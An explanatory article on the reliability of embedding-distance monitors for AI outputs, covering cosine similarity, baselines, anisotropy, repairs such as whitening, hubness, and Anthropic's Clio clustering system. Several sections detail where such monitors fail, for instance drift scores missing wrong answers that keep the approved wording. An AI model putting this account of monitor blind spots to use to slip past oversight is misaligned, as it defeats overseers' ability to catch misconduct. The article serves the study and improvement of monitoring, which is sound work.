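# How reliable are embedding distances for monitoring AI systems?

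## What does an embedding distance measure, and how is it used to watch AI systems?

An embedding model, or encoder, is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector. This vector is the text's embedding, and it has the same length whether the text is a word or a paragraph. Developers train encoders to give texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions, so simple arithmetic on two vectors can estimate how alike the texts are. Search engines use this to find relevant documents even when they share no words with the query.

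A newer use of embedding distances is overseeing AI systems. A company's chatbot produces far more text than its staff can read, so engineers may embed the outputs and monitor the distances between them. An output far from the usual ones could mean that the system has changed, and a request close to a known case of misuse could also be misuse. These monitors often use an off-the-shelf encoder, with no further training for the monitoring task. Their reliability depends first on what the distance between two embeddings measures.

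### From text to vector

An encoder splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one vector for each. Every token's vector also depends on the tokens around it, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". Pooling then reduces these vectors to one. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tried three ways of pooling: keeping only the vector of a special token at the start of the text, taking the largest value in each position, and averaging, which they made the default. Many encoders finish with normalisation, which divides the vector by its own length so that only its direction remains.

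Both Anthropic and academic researchers have used the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 to study AI outputs. According to its Hugging Face model card, *all-mpnet-base-v2*, it averages the token vectors, normalises the result and returns 768 numbers. By default it also drops everything after the first 384 word pieces, so the end of a long answer does not affect the embedding.

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

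$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For $u=(3,4)$ and $v=(4,3)$, the numerator is $12+12=24$, each vector has length $\sqrt{9+16}=5$, and the cosine is $24/25=0.96$. Doubling $u$ to $(6,8)$ leaves the cosine unchanged because it depends only on the vectors' directions. The cosine ranges from -1 to 1, and cosine distance is one minus the cosine, which is 0.04 in this example.

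### How training gives the cosine a meaning

The cosine calculation does not guarantee that two messages scoring 0.96 have nearly the same meaning. Reimers and Gurevych showed that cosine is a poor measure of similarity in meaning when the embedding model lacks suitable training. They averaged the token vectors of BERT, a language model from 2018, and compared the cosines of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings from 0 to 5. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, scaled so that 100 means the two rankings match perfectly. Plain BERT averaged 54.81 over seven datasets, worse than an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The average rose to 74.89 after training on about a million sentence pairs, labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

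Most later encoders learn by contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of other texts apart. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), a survey, gives the standard loss, InfoNCE:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{s(x,y_i^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $x$ is a text, $y^+$ is its match, the $y_i^-$ are $N$ other texts, $s$ is the similarity (usually the cosine) and $\tau$, the temperature, is a small number that magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability of picking the true match from among the candidate texts, and training pushes it towards one. *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders* (2026) still applies this method to large language models. In *DiffCSE* (2022), BERT's average correlation with human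 ratings rises from 56.70 to 76.16 after training with a contrastive method called SimCSE. *SimCSE* (2021) suggests that this is because plain BERT already placed matching texts close together but crowded all other texts together as well.

The loss depends only on the gaps between similarities. A match at 0.9 and a non-match at 0.6 give the same loss as a match at 0.5 and a non-match at 0.2. Spearman's correlation, the usual test, depends only on the order of the pairs. So training and testing both reward an encoder for ranking pairs correctly, but neither gives a cosine of 0.7 the fixed meaning that a monitor needs if it acts whenever a reading crosses 0.7.

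An embedding distance also depends on which texts were paired in training. The training pool of all-mpnet-base-v2 holds 1.17 billion pairs. About 726 million come from Reddit comments, and others pair questions with answers, titles with abstracts, or papers with papers they cite. A question and its answer do not mean the same thing, so a small distance suggests that two texts belong together more than that they agree. Reimers and Gurevych encountered this difference in a set of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where two arguments counted as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. An encoder trained on such ratings reached a correlation of 74.13 when its training covered all three topics, but 50.65 on a topic left out of training. An off-the-shelf encoder used in a monitor has not been trained on the kind of similarity the monitor is meant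 to measure.

### Four readings that monitors take

The simplest monitor compares the embeddings of two texts, such as an answer and the document it should be based on. If their cosine similarity is low, the monitor sends the answer to a fact-checker. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, list embedding-based methods as one of five families of techniques for detecting statements a model has made up. They warn that these methods can perform worse on unfamiliar subjects and in languages with little training data.

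Often there is no second text to compare an output with, so engineers compare it with an average instead. They embed, for example, a thousand outputs they consider normal and take the mean vector, the centroid $c$. Each new output $x$ with embedding $e(x)$ gets a drift score, $1-\cos(e(x),c)$, and a high score sends it to human review. This method needs no examples of misconduct, which helps when nobody knows in advance what will go wrong. But it works only if the encoder gives misconduct unusual embeddings. The centroid can also represent normal outputs poorly. If half of them are computer code and half are cooking advice, the mean falls somewhere between the two groups, where no normal output lies.

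A firm with a file of known bad cases can instead compare each new text with those cases and flag it if the highest cosine similarity is high. Because a match identifies a specific precedent, the firm may let it block a request without human review.

Monitors can also compare whole batches of outputs, such as this week's and last month's. The simplest method measures the distance between the two batches' centroids, or average embeddings. More sensitive methods also detect changes in spread, such as when outputs split into two groups but their average stays the same. Engineers use a batch's drift score to decide whether to rerun safety tests or withdraw an update, but the score doesn't show whether any particular output is bad.

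### Thresholds and detection rates

All four readings are numbers, and a decision needs a cut-off, or threshold. Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are bad, and flags every output with a drift score above 0.4:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good outputs | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The true-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of good outputs that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Even with this low false-positive rate, only about one in four of the 65 flagged outputs is bad, because good outputs are so much more common. A lower threshold would catch more of the bad outputs but also raise more false alarms.

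Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all possible thresholds with the AUC, the chance that a random bad case scores above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two bad outputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three good ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the bad output scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. Like the rank correlation, the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so knowing that a detector has an excellent AUC isn't enough to choose a threshold.

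### Reliability and validity

A bank might monitor its customer assistant with a drift score, the distance between each answer's embedding and the centroid of last month's approved answers. The monitor is reliable if the score stays the same as long as the assistant's conduct does, and valid if the score tracks that conduct. If the assistant starts telling customers that an overdraft is free when it costs £20, the score may hardly change, however often the bank repeats the measurement, because the wrong answer shares its topic and nearly all its words with the approved one. The monitor would then be reliable but invalid. If an update instead makes the assistant give the same correct advice in bullet points and the scores jump, the monitor is unreliable, because the score has changed while the conduct has not. This can happen even if the encoder always gives the same text the same vector,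 since the assistant can word the same advice in many ways.

Engineers accept these risks partly because the method takes so little computation. To find the closest pair among 10,000 sentences, BERT had to process all 49,995,000 pairs, which Reimers and Gurevych estimated took about 65 hours on one graphics processor. An encoder processes each sentence only once, which took about five seconds, and computing the cosines took another hundredth of a second. The method also needs only text, so an outside auditor or a customer can monitor a model whose weights and inner activity remain secret. However, the monitor has no access to anything the model leaves out of its text.

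### Two models in conversation

In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) used all-mpnet-base-v2 to detect when a conversation was going wrong. They connected two older open models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, so that each read only the other's latest output and replied with at most 50 tokens. They ran 50 conversations of 25 turns, each starting from a different seed sentence. They inspected the conversations manually and found that in 35 of them, both models began repeating the same or similar text and continued until the end.

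To detect this automatically, they measured the cosine distance between each output and the one before it. A conversation counted as converged when the distance stayed below a cut-off for three steps in a row. Of the four measures they tried, cosine distance gave the "clearest signal", dropping sharply at the collapse and staying low.

This task is about as easy as embedding monitoring gets. The failure is repetition, which the distance between consecutive outputs measures almost by definition, and two measures of plain word overlap showed similar trends. Maiti and colleagues chose the cut-offs by comparison with manually labelled runs and report no true-positive or false-positive rate, so it is hard to say how well the rule would work on other models. Because the rule flags only small distances, it would also miss the failures in some conversations that never converged but wandered far from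 their subject or broke abruptly into code and lists.

### Clio, an encoder inside a larger system

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, also uses embeddings on live traffic, but for a narrower purpose. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which Claude first reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted overall, in at most two English sentences. The model all-mpnet-base-v2 then embeds only this summary, not the conversation. An algorithm called k-means groups the embeddings by assigning each one to the nearest of $k$ centroids, moving every centroid to the mean of its members, and repeating. To name a group, Claude reads 50 summaries from inside it and the 50 outside summaries closest to its centroid, so that the name reflects what distinguishes the group.

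The summaries are all short, in English and in roughly the same style, which removes much of what could distort a distance between raw texts. The question also affects which conversations end up close together. Conversations about tax group together when the question is about topic, but scatter when it is about the user's prompting style. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages, the system identified the correct topic, out of 20 broad ones, 94% of the time, and no language fell below 92%. On chats about harmful subjects, the figure was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which also lowered the quality of the synthetic chats. Both figures measure the whole pipeline, including Claude's summaries and its final sorting of groups into topics, so they don't show how reliable the encoder is on its own.

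Clio has caught real abuse, including a network of automated accounts that requested search-engine keywords on a single topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Clio grouped the requests together, and staff traced the pattern to the network, which Anthropic removed. Coordinated abuse suits this method because repeated, similar requests form a dense group. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and that Anthropic takes no automated action based on a cluster alone. They estimate that a run costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, including $45 for Claude's reading and summarising. The estimate doesn't list the embedding step. At a twentieth of a cent per conversation, a language model could already read everything in such a sample in 2024, which weakens the case for relying on distances just because they are cheap.

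Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, according to an August 2026 notice on its web page *Clio* (2024). Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the same sequence of summaries, embeddings and k-means, but does not name the current encoder. Anthropic now merges some groups that are too small to release, whereas the 2024 version discarded them, so a published group can mix distinct activities.

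The appendix reports that two runs on the same data produce different groupings, partly because Claude words the same behaviour differently from one summary to the next. Anthropic also notes that the accuracy figures from 2024 apply to questions about topic. The original tests did not cover questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt, which are often the ones that matter for oversight. Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and uses the open-ended groups for a qualitative picture of what each category contains.

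Outside researchers now work with these outputs too. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from spring 2026, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic ran the system on another 250,000 conversations and found requests that broke its election rules in about 0.002% of them, or about five conversations. A count this small more likely comes from Claude classifying each conversation directly than from clustering embeddings.

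## Why do unrelated texts score as similar?

GiliGold posted similarity scores from a multilingual version of the encoder E5 in *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A sentence about record company profits and another about painting on canvas had a cosine similarity of 0.75. The words "armadillo" and "read" scored 0.79, and "beautiful" and "wound" scored 0.85. A monitor that used 0.75 as its threshold for shared meaning would match almost any two texts.

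The encoder was working as its developers intended. Encoders differ widely in their random-pair baseline, the average cosine they give to unrelated texts. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured this baseline for 19 models. It ranged from 0.016 for all-mpnet-base, the family that Clio's encoder belongs to, to 0.996 for GPT-2, a 2019 language model that was not trained to compare texts.

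### The shared part of every embedding

The embeddings from one encoder usually have a mean far from zero. Call this mean $\mu$, and write the embedding of text $i$ as $e_i=\mu+r_i$, where the residual $r_i$ is whatever sets the text apart from the average. The dot product of two embeddings then has four terms:

$$e_1\cdot e_2=\mu\cdot\mu+\mu\cdot r_1+\mu\cdot r_2+r_1\cdot r_2$$

Let $M$ be the squared length of $\mu$ and $R$ the mean squared length of the residuals. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, residuals tend to be nearly perpendicular to $\mu$, so the two middle terms are small. If the two residuals are also about equally long, the last term is $\rho R$, where $\rho$ is their correlation, measured as the cosine of the angle between them. Each embedding has a squared length of about $M+R$, which gives

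$$\cos(e_1,e_2)\approx\frac{M+\rho R}{M+R}$$

For unrelated texts, $\rho$ averages about zero, which leaves a baseline similarity of $M/(M+R)$. Most encoders normalise their output, so $M+R=1$ and the baseline is $M$.

Only $\rho$ depends on how the two texts relate to each other. If $\rho$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the cosine rises from 0.92 to 0.96 for an encoder with $M=0.92$ and $R=0.08$. For an encoder with $M=0.11$ and $R=0.89$, the same change raises the cosine from 0.11 to 0.555, an increase about eleven times as large.

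Both encoders still put the pairs in the same order, because the cosine rises whenever $\rho$ does. A high baseline therefore doesn't affect a search engine that only needs the best matches, or a detector's AUC, but it does affect a fixed cut-off. Consider a monitor that flags every output with a drift score above 0.4. If its normal outputs have an average $\rho$ of 0.5 with one another, their centroid has squared length $M+0.5R$, and an output on an unrelated subject has a cosine of $M/\sqrt{M+0.5R}$ with it. Under the encoder with $M=0.92$, this output gets a drift score of 0.06, so the monitor would never raise an alarm. Under the encoder with $M=0.11$, it gets 0.85, while a typical normal output gets 0.26.

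*Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) measured the length of the mean vector for 38 encoders, using 100,000 sentences from the English Wikipedia. The lengths ranged from 0.19 to 0.86, and squaring them gives baselines of roughly 0.04 to 0.74. Twenty of the encoders had a mean of length 0.75 or more, which implies a baseline above 0.56. However, Ren and colleagues had deliberately added encoders with long means, so this proportion is a poor guide to encoders in general.

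The baseline depends on the texts and the instructions as well as the encoder. A bank's assistant talks mostly about banking, so random pairs of its answers will have a higher average cosine than random pairs of Wikipedia sentences. Some encoders also expect a short description of the task before each text. For one version of E5, Ren and colleagues found that adding an instruction to classify the text raised the length of the mean from 0.849 to 0.926, so the baseline rose from 0.72 to 0.86 with no change in the texts themselves. Language had much less effect. The length was 0.843 when they pooled ten languages instead of using English alone.

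### Why training leaves the baseline high

E5's developers write in the model card *e5 large* that cosines between about 0.7 and 1.0 are "known and expected", and they attribute this range to the low temperature, 0.01, in their contrastive loss. A developer adds in the discussion *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity* that the widely used sentence-transformers library defaults to 0.05, and that in preliminary experiments the lower temperature narrowed the range of scores but improved the ranking.

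The formula for the cosine shows why training at a low temperature can succeed without spreading the embeddings out. The InfoNCE loss depends on the gaps between similarities, divided by the temperature $\tau$. The shared part $M$ cancels out of these gaps, leaving a quantity proportional to $R/\tau$. An encoder with $R=0.2$ and $\tau=0.01$ therefore gets the same loss as one with $R=1$ and $\tau=0.05$ if their residuals have the same correlations, even though the first has a baseline of 0.8 and the second has a baseline of 0.

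A revision of another popular encoder suggests that the baseline matters little for ranking. BAAI, a research institute in Beijing, warns in its model card for *bge-base-en* (2023) that scores lie between about 0.6 and 1, so a score above 0.5 does not mean that two sentences are similar. BAAI released version 1.5 partly to ease this problem. Ren and colleagues measured a fall in the length of the mean embedding from 0.82 to 0.59, which cuts the baseline from 0.67 to 0.35. The encoder's average score over 56 benchmark tasks rose only from 63.36 to 63.55, but a monitor with a cut-off of 0.6 would have behaved very differently after the upgrade.

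*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) reports that the E5 encoder gives 82.6% of the sentence pairs in a standard similarity test a cosine of at least 0.8, although the human ratings in that test range from 0 to 5. A cut-off therefore has to be calibrated for the encoder and texts being used.

### Narrow cones and rogue dimensions

Researchers noticed the problem in language models before they studied it in encoders. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine between vectors for random words in the layers of BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo. The average would be zero if the vectors were spread evenly over all directions, but it was well above zero in almost every layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from the second layer to the eighth, then rose to nearly 1 in the last. Ethayarajh described the vectors as lying in a narrow cone.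 An uneven spread over directions is called anisotropy.

To correct for this, Ethayarajh subtracted the baseline from every reading. Two uses of a word with a cosine of 0.95 look almost identical, but they are unusually far apart if random words average 0.99. Subtraction removes $M$ but leaves the differences in $R$. In the example with two encoders, it turns the readings of 0.96 and 0.555 into 0.04 and 0.445, which still look quite different. Also dividing by $1-M$ gives 0.5 in both cases, as far as the approximation holds.

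Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each dimension, or entry, of a vector contributes to the high cosines. They could do this because a cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension. They called dimensions that dominate the sum "rogue". In two late layers of XLNet, another language model, one of the 768 dimensions contributed more than 99% of the average cosine between random words. In the final layer, this dimension had a mean value of 180, while the mean over all the others was -0.084.

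A rogue dimension whose value is large but nearly constant raises every cosine by about the same amount, which doesn't change the order of the pairs. If its value also varies a lot, it determines which pairs look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by deleting dimensions and recomputing the cosines. In BERT's eleventh layer, after they deleted one dimension, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones, so the original cosines had mostly reflected that dimension. Yet in GPT-2 and XLNet, setting the rogue dimensions to zero hardly changed the words the models predicted. Many of these dimensions responded strongly to full stops or to the first position in the input, neither of which a monitor would want to measure.

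### Why a high baseline is not the same as a crowded space

Many studies after Ethayarajh's measured anisotropy by the average cosine between random pairs of embeddings. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) objected in *IsoScore* that the average cosine measures something else. A set of vectors is isotropic when its variance is the same in every direction. Adding one fixed vector to every embedding can push the average cosine close to 1 without changing the variance. Subtracting the mean brings the average cosine close to zero, however uneven the variance is.

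Their alternative, IsoScore, ignores the mean. It starts from the principal directions, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the embeddings vary along them. If the variances along the $n$ principal directions are $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, the definition simplifies to

$$k=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \text{IsoScore}=\frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

where $k$ is the effective number of dimensions in use. A flat cloud centred on zero with variances 1 and 1 has $k=2$ and an IsoScore of 1. With variances 75 and 1, $k$ is 1.03 and the IsoScore is about 0.03, because nearly all the points lie along a line. The average cosine is about zero for both clouds, so it cannot tell them apart.

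An accepted finding, based on average cosine, was that language models' vectors crowd together more in later layers. But Rudman and colleagues found no significant fall in IsoScore between early and late layers, and IsoScore was below 0.18 for every model they tested. Some later work, such as *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026), reports both numbers as measures of different things.

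Parupudi's measurements show how far they can diverge in text embeddings. The last column gives what Parupudi calls rogue-dimension dominance, the share of all variance that falls in the single most variable dimension:

| Model | Contrastive training | Random-pair baseline | IsoScore | Largest dimension's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 0.996 | 0.002 | 41.1% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | Yes | 0.406 | 0.008 | 2.6% |
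| BERT-base | No | 0.549 | 0.064 | 1.5% |
| Multilingual BERT | No | 0.445 | 0.068 | 0.5% |
| all-mpnet-base | Yes | 0.016 | 0.222 | 0.3% |
| E5-large | Yes | 0.696 | 0.118 | 0.2% |
| BGE-large | Yes | 0.308 | 0.124 | 0.2% |

E5-large gives unrelated texts higher similarity scores than BERT does, even though its dominant dimension is much smaller. The scores are high because its embeddings all share a long common vector, which does little harm to the ranking.

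### When cosine is the right measure

If a few dimensions can dominate the cosine, another formula might work better. Parupudi tested 19 formulas for comparing vectors, none of which need fitting, on 19 encoders, from small sentence encoders to language models with seven billion parameters. The seven datasets covered graded similarity, paraphrases, and whether one sentence follows from another. For each combination, Parupudi computed Spearman's correlation between the scores and the human labels, where the maximum is 1 instead of 100.

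Parupudi called an encoder crowded if its largest dimension held more than 1% of the variance, and well spread otherwise. Cosine's correlation averaged 0.602 on the ten well-spread encoders and 0.324 on the nine crowded ones. On the crowded encoders, the best alternative to cosine raised the correlation by 0.055, which is only part of that gap. On the well-spread encoders, the average gain was only 0.001, which chance could easily produce. Several of the alternatives, such as the angle itself, order the pairs almost exactly as cosine does.

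The best-performing formulas all limit the influence of a single large entry. The best of them replaces each entry with its rank within the vector and then correlates the ranks, so an enormous entry has no more effect than one that is barely the largest. It gained 0.053 by itself, so the overall gain of 0.055 does not come from picking whichever formula happened to do best on each dataset. Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences rather than squared ones, gained 0.028.

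The largest dimension's share of variance predicted the gain from the alternatives well, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the 19 encoders and a linear correlation of 0.95. Without GPT-2, an extreme case, the linear correlation falls to 0.91. The random-pair baseline predicted the gain less well, with a linear correlation of 0.69. Model size didn't explain the pattern. Among the seven-billion-parameter models, the alternatives gained 0.067 on Qwen2.5 but 0.004 on SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which has had contrastive training. Vector length didn't explain it either, since normalising every embedding left the gains almost unchanged.

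To test whether the dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi removed the ten largest principal directions from every encoder and scored the pairs again. On the crowded encoders, cosine's correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417 and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%, so the effect depends on which directions are removed. The test doesn't quite prove that uneven variance is the cause, because removing a direction also removes any other information it carries.

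This is good news for most monitors, because engineers who use a fine-tuned encoder are unlikely to gain anything by replacing cosine with another simple formula. The all-mpnet-base encoder, for example, is well spread. Crowding is a greater risk for teams that skip the encoder and average the internal vectors of a general language model. But some embedding models are crowded too. E5-Mistral is crowded despite its contrastive training, and multilingual BERT is well spread without any. Measuring the variance of each dimension on a sample of texts takes little work and is a better test for crowding than checking how the model was trained.

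Parupudi's datasets contain short, mostly English texts, and none of them tests a monitor. Cosine was the best simple formula, but on the well-spread encoders it reached a correlation of only 0.236 on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. No alternative did better there, so the weakness lies in the embeddings rather than the formula for comparing them.

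### Can a cosine be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raised a more basic doubt. Working at Netflix, they studied linear models of the kind that recommend films. Let $X$ be a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, recording who watched what. The model learns two matrices, $A$ and $B$, such that $XAB^\top$ comes close to $X$. Each row of $XA$ is a vector for a user and each row of $B$ a vector for a film, and the dot product of the two predicts the user's interest. One common way to train the model is to minimise

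$$\lVert X-XAB^\top\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert AB^\top\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises large values. Both contain $A$ and $B$ only as the product $AB^\top$. If $D is any diagonal matrix with positive entries, replacing $A$ with $AD$ and $B$ with $BD^{-1}$ gives the same product, $ADD^{-1}B^\top=AB^\top$, so the predictions and the loss stay the same. But the replacement stretches each coordinate of the film vectors by a different factor, which changes the angles between them.

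Two films and one user are enough to show the effect:

| Film vectors | User vector | Predictions | Cosine between the films |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, -1) | (4, 2) | 6 and 2 | 0 |
| (2, 1) and (2, -1) | (2, 2) | 6 and 2 | 0.6 |
| (1, 3) and (1, -3) | (4, 2/3) | 6 and 2 | -0.8 |

Doubling the films' first coordinate gives a cosine of $(4-1)/5=0.6$. Tripling the second coordinate instead gives $(1-9)/10=-0.8$. In both cases the user's vector shrinks to compensate, so the predictions stay the same and we can't use them to tell which cosine is right. Steck and colleagues showed that if the model has as many dimensions as films, one permitted choice of $D$ makes the cosine between any two different films zero.

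The result depends on how the model is trained. If the penalty applies to $XA$ and $B$ separately, stretching one and shrinking the other changes the loss, and the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines match people's sense of similarity. They proved nothing about deep networks, but they expect similar or larger problems there because training often constrains different layers in different ways.

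This argument mostly fails for contrastive encoders because their loss usually contains the cosines, so a stretch that changed the cosines would generally change the loss too. Steck and colleagues list training on cosine similarity among their remedies. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that the vectors must have unit length during training. Normalising them afterwards is too late, because training has already produced an arbitrary stretch.

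Bouhsine's proof for recommendation models has a gap, though. Bouhsine claims that no uneven stretch can keep all the film vectors at unit length, but the vectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ are a counterexample. Multiplying their first coordinates by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and their second coordinates by $\sqrt{0.5}$ preserves both lengths and changes the cosine from 0 to 0.5. No such stretch preserves every length when there are many films whose coordinates vary freely, so the conclusion should hold for realistic data.

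The doubt applies more strongly to language models used as encoders without further training. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* that such a model scores each candidate word by the dot product of a vector for the context and a vector for the word. Stretching one and shrinking the other leaves that score unchanged, just as with users and films. Other parts of the model or its training may fix the scales, but predicting words well does not by itself determine the cosine between two contexts.

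A cosine score depends on which texts the developers paired in training, even when that score is unique. Bouhsine therefore goes too far in concluding that the scores of sentence-transformers encoders reflect "genuine semantic relationships".

### Repairing the space, and what repairs destroy

Engineers can keep the formula and change the embeddings before comparing them. The mildest change is centring, which subtracts the mean vector $\mu$ from every embedding. The cosine of two centred embeddings is the correlation of their residuals, $\rho$, so unrelated texts score about zero under any encoder.

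Centring can also remove information useful for monitoring. If engineers compute $\mu$ from the assistant's own normal outputs, they subtract whatever those outputs have in common, including their usual subject and tone. The centroid of the centred outputs is then the zero vector, which has no direction, so a drift score based on cosine similarity to it is undefined. The mean should therefore come from a broader collection of texts. Even then, a text close to the mean has only a short vector left after centring, and normalising that vector magnifies small, incidental differences in wording. In one experiment on text length, centring reversed a real effect.

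Centring also does not correct uneven variance. Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well their cosines matched human ratings of word similarity. Centring helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still determined the result. Standardisation worked best. It subtracts the mean and then divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so that all dimensions vary equally. Converting the entries to ranks also helped in every layer of every model, though often less.

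A more selective approach removes only the top principal directions. One such method, all-but-the-top, centres the embeddings and then deletes about one direction for every hundred dimensions. This works only if those directions carry little useful information. In Parupudi's experiment, removing ten directions lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014 on the well-spread encoders, because their leading directions did carry useful information. The loss could be worse for a monitor. If an assistant's outputs vary mainly between helpful answers and refusals, the top direction may separate the two, and without it the monitor could miss a sudden rise in refusals.

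Ren and colleagues tried an even smaller change, removing only the direction of the mean. Classification performance clearly improved for 29 of their 38 encoders and clearly worsened for none, but the gains were small. In a closer comparison of five encoders, the average score over several hundred tasks rose by 0.08 to 0.69 percentage points for the four with long means and fell by 0.05 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has almost no shared vector to remove. Such small effects fit the formula for the cosine, in which $M$ has little effect on the order of the pairs.

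A stronger repair helped plain BERT in some tests but not others. Li and colleagues trained a reversible neural network to map BERT's embeddings onto an even, bell-shaped distribution. They blamed the unevenness of the original space partly on word frequency, since BERT places common words close to the origin and scatters rare ones far from it. On one similarity benchmark, fitting the map to the benchmark's own sentences raised the correlation with human ratings from 59.04 to 70.72 (out of 100). Fitting it to sentences from other datasets gave 58.56, slightly worse than no repair. On a different benchmark, even fitting the map to that benchmark's own sentences lowered the score a little. A monitor's repair could likewise stop helping once the traffic no longer resembles the texts used to fit it.

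Whitening is the most drastic of the common repairs. It centres the embeddings, rotates them onto their principal directions and divides each direction by its standard deviation. This makes the variance equal in every direction, so the IsoScore is 1 on the texts used for the fit. But a direction in which texts barely differ then counts as much as one that separates subjects, so whitening can increase the effect of noise on distances. It lowered the average score of each of the five encoders that Ren and colleagues tested, by 0.64 to 5.18 points, and the encoder whose mean embedding was longest lost the most. They tried only one version of whitening and didn't tune it to the task.

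Small reference sets make this worse. A thousand centred outputs can vary in at most 999 directions, so with an encoder that returns 1,024 numbers, at least 25 directions have no variance. To avoid dividing by zero, engineers add a small constant to each variance. Ren and colleagues used one millionth, which means whitening multiplies any movement along those directions by a thousand. A harmless difference in a new output could then affect the distance more than a real change in the assistant's behaviour.

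## Can a monitor trust the nearest neighbours it finds?

A high baseline raises every cosine by about the same amount, so it doesn't change the order of the matches. A monitor that looks up the closest known cases relies on that order, but it can still be misleading. Some texts appear among the nearest neighbours of many others, including unrelated ones, while other texts never appear as neighbours. Researchers had already encountered this problem in music search and fingerprint identification when *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) explained its cause.

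### Counting how often a text is found

The k-occurrence of a point $x$, written $N_k(x)$, is the number of other points in a collection that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. A point with an unusually high count is a hub, and a point with a count at or near zero is an antihub.

Every point has exactly $k$ nearest neighbours, so the counts in a collection of $n$ points add up to $nk$ and average $k$. A hub can therefore appear in more neighbour lists only if other points appear in fewer. With 1,000 texts and $k=10$, the lists have 10,000 places in total. If twenty hubs fill 400 places each, the other 980 texts share the remaining 2,000, or about two each.

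Hubness is the skewness of the counts:

$$S_k=\frac{\text{mean of }(N_k-k)^3}{\sigma^3}$$

where $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. It is zero when the counts spread evenly around $k$ and positive when a few are very large. Radovanović and colleagues measured it for 10,000 random points whose coordinates followed a bell curve, with $k=5$. The skewness was 0.118 in three dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100.

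### Why some points are close to everything

As the number of dimensions grows, the distances between random points become more alike, an effect called distance concentration. For normally distributed data, the standard deviation of the distances is about 42% of their average in three dimensions, but 2.6% in 768 dimensions, the size of an all-mpnet-base-v2 embedding. When all points are almost equally far away, a small change in distance can change which one is nearest.

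Points near the centre of the data have that head start. The squared distance between two points is

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert y\rVert^2-2\,x\cdot y$$

and the last term averages zero for random points around the origin. In 768 dimensions their squared lengths average 768, with a standard deviation of about 39, so two typical points have a squared distance of about 1,536. A point with a squared length of 690, two standard deviations below average, has an average squared distance of only 1,458 from the others. Seen from a typical point, the squared distances to all the others have a standard deviation of about 68, so this head start of 78 is larger than the ordinary variation. In three dimensions a central position helps much less, because a point near the edge usually has closer neighbours around it.

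Cosine similarity can give the same advantage. If the embeddings have unit length and mean $\mu$, the average cosine between text $i$, with embedding $e_i$, and the whole collection is $e_i\cdot\mu$. Texts whose embeddings point more towards the mean therefore have higher cosine similarity to the collection on average.

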